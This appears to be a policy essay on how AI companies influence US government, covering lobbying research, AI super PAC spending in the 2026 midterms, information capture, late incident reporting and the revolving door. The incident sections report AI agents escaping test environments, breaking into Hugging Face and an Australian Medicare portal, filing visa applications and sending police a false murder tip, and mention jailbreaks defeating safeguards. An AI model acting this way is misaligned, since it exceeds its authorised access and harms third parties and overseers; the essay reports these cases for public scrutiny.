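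The experiment probably understates how much access a large donor can expect. CREDO never claimed that its members had given to the politician they wanted to meet, and someone who puts $25 million into a super PAC sends a much stronger signal than one word in an email. But Sam Altman or Dario Amodei could probably get a meeting without giving anything, because officials want to know what their companies' models can do. Donations may matter more to a little-known startup or an advocacy group.

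Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the meetings helped the bill. Only nine more members cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Former officials brought in 56% of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for ability and knowledge, while critics say they pay for contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested this by comparing the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staffers before and after their old bosses left Congress. A lobbyist knows as much about health policy the day after a senator retires as the day before, so a sudden drop in revenue reflects the value of knowing the senator.

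Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average after the senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting. A swing against one party cannot explain it, because the researchers compared these lobbyists with others whose old bosses were from the same party and chamber and had stayed in office. Lobbyists lost a lot if their old boss had sat on a powerful committee that handles taxes or spending, and had no measurable loss otherwise. The Senate result comes from 88 lobbyists, and the researchers found no clear overall effect for former House staffers. They also left out lobbyists who work directly for a company, as many of the AI companies' lobbyists do.

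Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They could not see whom the lobbyists met, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to that politician's campaign. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defense committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start working on defense. Lobbyists whose main asset was knowledge of health care would have no reason to make that switch.

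Expertise still had some value. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than generalists to belong to the other party, as one would expect if politicians want information that their allies cannot give them. Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, but more consistently for connections. Lobbyists with ties to a party also earned more when it was in power, while specialists did not earn more when Congress became more active on their subject.

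*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. If Bertrand and colleagues are right, AI companies will now pay more for lobbyists with Democratic connections, and some of the connections they paid for in 2025 have lost value.

These two studies measure what clients pay for, which may differ from what they get. Clients who cannot tell why a bill passed or failed could keep paying for well-connected lobbyists who make little difference.

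### Whether a meeting moves a decision

Some evidence suggests that companies gain from meetings with officials. Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 to find meetings between corporate executives and key policymakers. Around those meetings, the companies' shares did better than market movements would predict. The companies also seem to have received more government contracts afterward and to have been more likely to get regulatory relief, which Brown and Huang measured by the tone of news about regulation.

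A company may get a meeting because it is already about to win a contract or receive other good news. Brown and Huang's best evidence against this explanation comes from the 2016 election, when companies with access to the Obama administration lost it. Their shares did significantly worse after the result. But Democratic policies may also have suited these companies, so investors may have been reacting to the change in policy rather than to the loss of access.

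*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying campaigns, found much less influence. It examined 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington, whereas case studies usually cover famous fights. Leech and Pfaff note that no other study of this kind has chosen its issues at random. According to UNC Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, the team followed the issues for four years, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides, and studied 20,000 lobbying reports.

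Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. The two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The best predictor of the outcome was the existing policy, which usually stayed in place.

Money can have influence even when the law doesn't change. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that large groups are often on both sides of an issue, so their resources cancel out. It adds that a few top interests already have policies they like and spend heavily to keep them. A study of attempts to change the law would record many of their victories as no change.

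The US federal government has few binding rules for frontier AI models, so a company that wants none only has to prevent change. A company that wants Congress to override state AI laws has a harder task because it has to change the law, and a 2025 attempt to impose a moratorium on those laws failed. Companies that want strict federal rules also have to change the law. Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest that both efforts will probably fail, however much anyone spends, and that the current mix of voluntary federal programs and state laws will last longer than either side would like.

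Influence over the details of a policy is easier to find. Companies objected to the 90-day testing period in the draft of Trump's June 2026 order, and the final version allowed 30 days. A researcher who asked only whether policy had changed would miss this effect.

### Whether the decision is worse

None of these studies measured whether the public was better or worse off. The contracts that Brown and Huang tracked may have gone to the best bidders, and the regulatory relief may have removed bad rules. As with capture, judging these outcomes would require an agreed measure of the public interest.

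A single decision can be easier to judge. The companies' objection to the 90-day testing period did no harm if government testers can finish in 30 days. If testers often run out of time and find serious problems after a model is on sale, the shorter period made the policy worse. The government could publish the number of tests left unfinished after 30 days, which would reveal nothing about the models.

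### The super PACs and their win rates

AI companies, executives and investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms, and each had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and push for stricter oversight. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised.

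The figures in the table come from a post-election count by Bloomberg, republished by NDTV Profit, and Public First reported its own spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% to 90% | 59% |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The gap probably comes from spending outside federal races and spending on ads without an explicit appeal for votes.

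*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. This condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If about $40 million of the $80 million could not be spent on elections, the group needed other money for much of its $63 million of midterm spending. It may have raised that money later or through its super PACs.

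Leading the Future's win rate mostly reflects the group's choice of candidates. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who would each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who would each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its support changes no votes.

Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners. Sledge's late-October analysis of federal records and independent race ratings found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED's reporting in Stan's article.

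Leading the Future's candidates in close races did badly. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each.

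*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. Their candidates won every race they were expected to win, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

The money may have had an effect despite these losses. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a national swing that carried Democrats to victory even in Texas. A Republican who lost by two points with $500,000 of help might have lost by three without it. A fairer test would compare candidates who had AI money with similar candidates who did not, by how far each ran ahead of or behind their party.

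The effect of campaign money may also be easier to find in primaries than in general elections. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, few people vote in it, and many of them do not know the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to build name recognition and shape candidates' positions on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

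White's *Election results* has the most useful numbers on this, though they again combine AI and cryptocurrency money. The spenders got the primary result they wanted for 80 of 88 seats, but only 72% of their money was on the winning side. They did worse in the expensive contests, where they faced active opposition.

### What the winners owe

Spending on a safe seat makes more sense as a way to gain access than as a way to change the result. A candidate who is certain to win does not need the help, but will be in office for years and knows who provided it. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that congressional offices treat donors better even when the donors gave to someone else. By this reasoning, a group that cares more about access to the next Congress than about changing who sits in it would be expected to have a high win rate.

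However, access may not bring agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, took a position close to its own.

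The best-known winning candidates Public First backed had agreed with it long before it spent anything on them. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, Rutinel in Colorado and Wiener in California. If Public First's money decided their races, it added two committed allies to Congress without lobbyists having to persuade anyone. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a way of helping allies.

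Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network can therefore block a bill if 41 senators oppose it, whether or not it helped them. But its plan for a national law that overrides state laws also needs 60 votes, and Democrats now control both chambers.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

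Bores lost, with 35% of the vote to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher's 39.1% when 85% had been counted, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Based on Bloomberg's count, his defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement.

But many other things could explain the four-point gap. Lasher had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on the race. Public First also spent $15 million on Bores's side, nearly double the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him, which makes it harder to attribute his defeat to Leading the Future's spending.

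Attacks from the AI industry's donors may even have helped Bores by giving him good publicity in a Democratic primary. Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates* (2026) quotes him telling CNN in February that he was hearing from constituents who had not heard of him before the super PAC's text messages. Bores had an interest in saying this, but Sledge reports that many observers also thought the attacks helped him.

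Even a clear win would have gained Leading the Future little on policy. The network kept one author of an AI law out of Congress, but Lasher, who won the seat, also campaigned on AI safety and wants AI regulation.

The race also cost the network money. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after heavy pushback from OpenAI's employees. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

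### Meta's refunds

Meta ran its own campaign, focused on the states. It planned to spend $65 million through four super PACs, including one supporting Republicans in Texas and one supporting Democrats in Illinois. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* notes that state races are fairly cheap to influence and that Meta seemed worried about a patchwork of state AI laws.

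Meta then took back $25 million, or 38% of the total. One super PAC refunded $22 million in July and August, and Meta's California group refunded another $3 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing the New York Times. A company spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and would not explain further.

Meta may have concluded from the Bores race that AI money was becoming a burden to the candidates it supported, or it may have had more money than useful places to spend it. Mark Zuckerberg was also lobbying Trump by phone against a new AI regulator in August, which may have seemed a cheaper way to get what Meta wanted. That could be only part of the explanation, because Meta's main worry was state laws, and a president has no vote in a state legislature such as Illinois's. Without the company's own account,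 the refunds show only that Meta no longer thought the last $25 million was worth spending.

### Deterrence

Money can also influence legislators without being spent. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a large fund, punished candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, as telling WIRED that the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone. Bores said after his defeat that powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

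If the threat of super PAC spending deters legislators, the effect won't appear in election results or votes. A legislator who is afraid of an $8 million attack does not introduce the bill, so Congress never votes on it and the super PAC never has to buy an ad. Kalla and Broockman compare research that looks only at money spent to police who decide that guns play little part in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future had $31.5 million left, and the super PAC finished the election with just over $20 million. That money could deter legislators even if the group never spends it.

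A super PAC with $50 million could spend $8 million each against only six legislators, but it can frighten many more. The sponsor of the first serious bill is the obvious target, so every legislator would rather someone else went first. If 50 legislators sponsor the bill together, the super PAC could spend only $1 million against each, which is much less frightening. Deterrence should therefore work best on bills with one prominent sponsor, as the RAISE Act's critics seem to have understood.

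Researchers could test whether super PACs deter legislators by looking at what they do before any vote. Retiring members have nothing to fear from a super PAC. If they sponsored AI bills more often than similar members running again, and the gap widened after Leading the Future announced its fund in August 2025, that would be evidence of deterrence. It would not be conclusive, because retiring members have less time to pass bills and may not bother to start. Draft bills would be better evidence, particularly if a member's staff had prepared one and shelved it after the attacks on Bores began.

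The evidence so far suggests that any deterrence was weak or did not last. Members of Congress still introduced many AI bills in the session that the super PACs were trying to influence, although a count of bills leaves out any that members were too afraid to write. Dozens of Democrats won on anti-tech platforms. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

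Groups that want stricter rules can frighten legislators too. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June to oppose the industry's networks, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and another $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Nobody can tell how much the spending affected the result, for the same reasons as in the Bores race, but other members may still take it as a warning.

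## Whose evidence officials rely on

Even officials who owe nothing to AI donors need to learn what AI models can do. For the newest models, their source is usually the developer, because hardly anyone else has used them. If officials have no other source of facts, a company can influence policy without giving money or asking for anything.

### Information capture

The law professor Wendy Wagner described this kind of influence in ordinary US rulemaking in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment on it, but nothing limits how much anyone may submit. Companies with large staffs can send more technical material than the agency can easily review, and small groups that cannot keep up drop out. Wagner called this information capture, and it can happen even if everything the companies send is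 accurate.

AI companies can also gain control by giving officials too little information. They hold the models, the results of most tests and the records of what went wrong, and outsiders often don't know what to ask for. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned companies withholding or selecting facts far more often than overloading officials with information.

Incident records are the clearest example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own logs of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. In each, a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

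No official could have done that search, because only Anthropic had the logs. Anthropic also chose which logs to search, and it looked at cybersecurity tests. In October it reported more incidents that the July search had not found, including one from May.

Drug makers also understand their products better than regulators do, but US law requires them to submit their trial data before they can sell a drug. No federal law requires the equivalent from AI developers, so officials depend much more on what those developers volunteer.

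### What public comments contain

Written comments are the easiest channel to study because agencies publish most of them. Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington used them to see whether companies have the information advantage that Wagner described. They found 40 federal requests for comment, from ten agencies, that dealt closely with AI and led to a government response such as a report or guidance. These requests had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and removed copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664.

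The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each sentence in the comments that cited something, along with the source. They checked its work against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four in five of those it returned were right. Simple rules sorted most of the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. A second model, Claude Opus 5, looked up the sources that the rules could not place. The researchers kept only the answers it was confident about, and 620 of the 623 they checked were correct. Errors of this size could badly distort the results for one comment but probably not averages over thousands, unless the models misread comments from some kinds of commenter more than others.

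Businesses cited less than any other kind of organization. The table converts the study's ratios into expected citations for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest this is because companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

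Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work, although the researchers had expected them to, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

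The paper's discussion says that businesses most often refer to their own research, which doesn't match its figures. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses also differed in that 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet passed peer review, though that percentage is based on only 117 citations.

The study is good evidence that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with references, but weaker evidence against information capture in AI. Its business category includes every company that commented, not just the few that build frontier models. A developer describing its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, and officials cannot learn about those tests elsewhere. The researchers also left out every attachment after the first, so a company that sent many reports with its comment would look the same as one that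 sent none.

They also could not tell whether the evidence changed any rule. Other research is mixed. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love looked at 854 federal rules and found that agencies had not changed the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

Public comments are only one way companies reach officials. Tran and colleagues think industry's real advantage lies in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A study of public comments would not include, for instance, what Anthropic told officials privately about Mythos in the spring of 2026.

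### What government testers can see

Officials can test a model themselves instead of taking the developer's word. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute do this, and both have depended on companies agreeing to give them access. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November the two governments' institutes published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model. The American testers reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, which officials would not have learned from the company's marketing alone.

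The June 2026 executive order made early access more formal but kept it voluntary. Companies that take part can still withhold their training data and internal test logs. The NSA's tests are classified, so a developer may have no way to check a result it disagrees with. Agencies don't always share access with each other, as CISA found with Mythos Preview.

Testing before release also misses much of what officials would want to know. Testers see how a model responds to their requests, but not what it did in the company's own tests, where many of the incidents of 2026 happened. They would need the company's logs for that, and they only have logs from tests they ran themselves. Those logs can still be informative. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI agents reportedly took unsanctioned actions on the live internet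 during the UK institute's cybersecurity tests.

Private evaluators sometimes see more than this. After the July incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate them independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary. These terms are generous, but a regulator with legal powers would not need the company's consent to continue investigating after eight weeks.

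Officials also learn about a model from other companies, as when Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) says the Wall Street Journal traced the restrictions that followed to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. Amazon's information was valuable because it came from outside Anthropic. But Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, so officials had to choose between the two companies' accounts unless they could test the claim themselves.

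### Late reports of incidents

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1 and did not report the breach, according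 to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. By these dates, OpenAI took 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to report it.

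Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI replied that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", and that it was giving the affected organizations technical information. Its email also said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

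OpenAI could justify waiting a few days to check, since a false alarm wastes everybody's time, but not four weeks, because it could have told officials in August what it suspected and corrected the details later. Its choice of inbox is easier to defend, since security researchers normally report software flaws that way and the email did describe a flaw. But OpenAI's chief executive had met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier, so the company had a faster route.

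Anthropic's late report concerned less damaging incidents. During testing, one of its models sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department said it had processed none of them and its systems were not compromised. On July 18 another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

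Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Dario Amodei then went to the White House on September 29 for the signing of the accord on AI safety and did not mention them. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 and published a report the following evening. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) quotes an official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews, and that it is helping the administration develop a process for reporting incidents. Its report called the real-world impact minimal, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

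The "hiding the ball" charge depends on what Amodei knew on September 29, which nobody has made public. If the company had just found the first suspicious log, saying nothing was reasonable. If it had already confirmed that its model was filing visa applications, Amodei had an unusually good chance to tell the president and did not take it.

The State Department and the police already had 20 incomplete applications and an anonymous tip in their files, but only Anthropic could tell them that these came from an AI model. Outsiders sometimes detect an agent's actions without being sure whose agent it is. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed, crude attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

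Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took most of that time, as it did at OpenAI. Requiring prompt notice would therefore fix only part of the problem, because a company that seldom searches its logs can report a finding promptly and still be months late.

On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees AI, said companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". It did not say what would happen to companies that failed to do so. It also described Anthropic's incidents as "fraudulent" use of government systems on the day it announced that the company had come forward. Officials have a right to be angry about late notice, but if disclosure brings harsh publicity and concealment carries no stated penalty, companies have a reason to look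 less carefully for incidents.

### The revolving door

Government also loses knowledge when the people who have it leave. The movement of people between government and the industries it oversees is called the revolving door, and AI companies hired several former officials in 2026.

| Person | Government post | New role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February |
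| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser in 2025 | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, July |
| Jessica Schumer | Chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers | OpenAI's policy work in the Northeast, September |
| Caulder Harvill-Childs | Aide to the speaker of Georgia's House | OpenAI's policy work in the Southeast, September |

These people bring different experience and connections. Liddell had also been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026), and had been out of the White House for five years. Schumer and Harvill-Childs came from policy jobs at Amazon and Meta, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Schumer is also the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, a connection that no rule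 about former officials would cover.

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that his new job is to help shape OpenAI's frontier AI policy and its internal governance. Someone who has helped write a government's AI plan knows which facts persuade officials and which questions they haven't thought to ask. That knowledge can help a company explain itself clearly or omit facts that officials are unlikely to ask about.

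The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that Anthropic has also hired former Biden officials, including Joel Meyer, who set up the Homeland Security Department's first AI task force and now runs the company's work for civilian federal agencies. Rishi Sunak also advises Anthropic. As UK prime minister, he founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests the company's models.

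Some of these relationships never appear in lobbying reports. Anthropic confirmed that it works with Harrison Fields, a deputy White House press secretary until August 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. Fields says he is not on Anthropic's staff and does not lobby for it. US law does not require consultants to register as lobbyists if they tell a company whom to approach and what to say but do not contact officials themselves.

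The main problem for government is probably a thinner staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was leaving within weeks and that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, also planned to leave. People leave government for many reasons, so these departures do not show that AI companies are poaching officials. But the remaining officials have less time and expertise to check what companies tell them. Financial News (2026) reports that academics and policy experts worry that AI companies are hiring much of the talent that future regulation will need.

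Officials who hope for a job at an AI company may also treat it leniently. This is hard to test, because a lenient decision looks much the same whether the official wanted a job or thought strict rules were a mistake.

There is a good case for some of this hiring. The companies hold technology that foreign governments want to steal, and a theft would hurt the public as well as shareholders. AI labs are recruiting from US intelligence to defend themselves, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Ball argues that AI labs will almost inevitably have to lead on governance, so their internal rules will matter more than most people realize (Exame, 2026, *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump*). If that is right, the public gains when people who understand government help write those rules.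 If working in government ruled out a later job in industry, fewer people who understand AI would work in government.

Cooling-off periods, which bar former officials from lobbying their old offices for a time, limit the use of contacts but do not replace the expertise the government has lost. Raising pay for technical staff and hiring people from the labs would help more with that.

### Who else is heard

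Officials' reliance on company evidence matters less if they also hear from people who can check it. But Public Citizen found that corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the US lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Many more organizations have started lobbying on AI since then, including universities and nonprofits, so the share may have changed.

The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which provides a more direct measure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 of these meetings on AI in 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics had one. The count doesn't distinguish courtesy calls from detailed negotiations, and the Commission had good reason to talk to the companies it was about to regulate. Still, it is hard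 to see why officials writing a law on a new technology would need 84 meetings with industry and only one with academics.

The group later complained about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code with input from nearly 1,000 participants. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that the companies building the models got their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies had much less interaction, mostly in large online sessions where they could submit questions and vote on other people's.

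The experts had reason to meet developers separately, because the developers knew which tests were feasible and had to decide whether to sign the code. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Birhane and colleagues describe the code growing weaker with each draft, but Meta still refused to sign the final version in July 2025.

In separate workshops, nobody else can challenge a company's claim when the company makes it. If a developer says a test would take six months, a university researcher who has run a similar one might know it takes six weeks. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that such people would bring useful evidence. Anyone could take part, and universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as much as businesses did. The drafters could have kept the workshops, published the companies' technical claims and invited replies before writing the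 next version.

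## Whether companies say the same in private as in public

When a developer lobbies in a closed meeting, outsiders cannot correct its false claims or argue against requests they have not seen. If a company calls for strict rules in public and sends legislators a weaker text in private, critics spend their effort on the public version. The company may then get credit for supporting strict rules while legislators pass a law based on the weaker text.

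Outsiders can rarely compare what a company says in private with what it says in public, because lobbying reports leave out the company's position and any text it supplied. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and freedom of information requests, which cover some companies more than others, so a company whose private drafts have never leaked is not necessarily more consistent than its rivals. Some difference is also normal, since an essay can stay general while a bill has to settle details and attract votes.

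### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. On June 20, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that OpenAI had asked officials to loosen the AI Act. TIME had obtained the documents from the European Commission under freedom of information rules.

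The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as high risk. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company wanted officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exemptions for tasks like drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and to be allowed to make safety updates without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

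The text the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments. The timing also weakens the case that the company was inconsistent, since it wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and before it released ChatGPT. A company can consistently want licenses for the most powerful future systems and think that GPT-3 did not need the strictest rules.

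The main difference was that OpenAI gave less detail in public. Altman did not say in his speeches which rules OpenAI considered too strict, and the groups most likely to dispute the paper saw it nine months after officials did, when Parliament had already voted. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

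### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

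The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would periodically review each company and its models. They would register with the department, but Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify their own qualifications. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

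To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that makes these risks worse as a source of danger, and says the department would have to explain why a milder measure would not work. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

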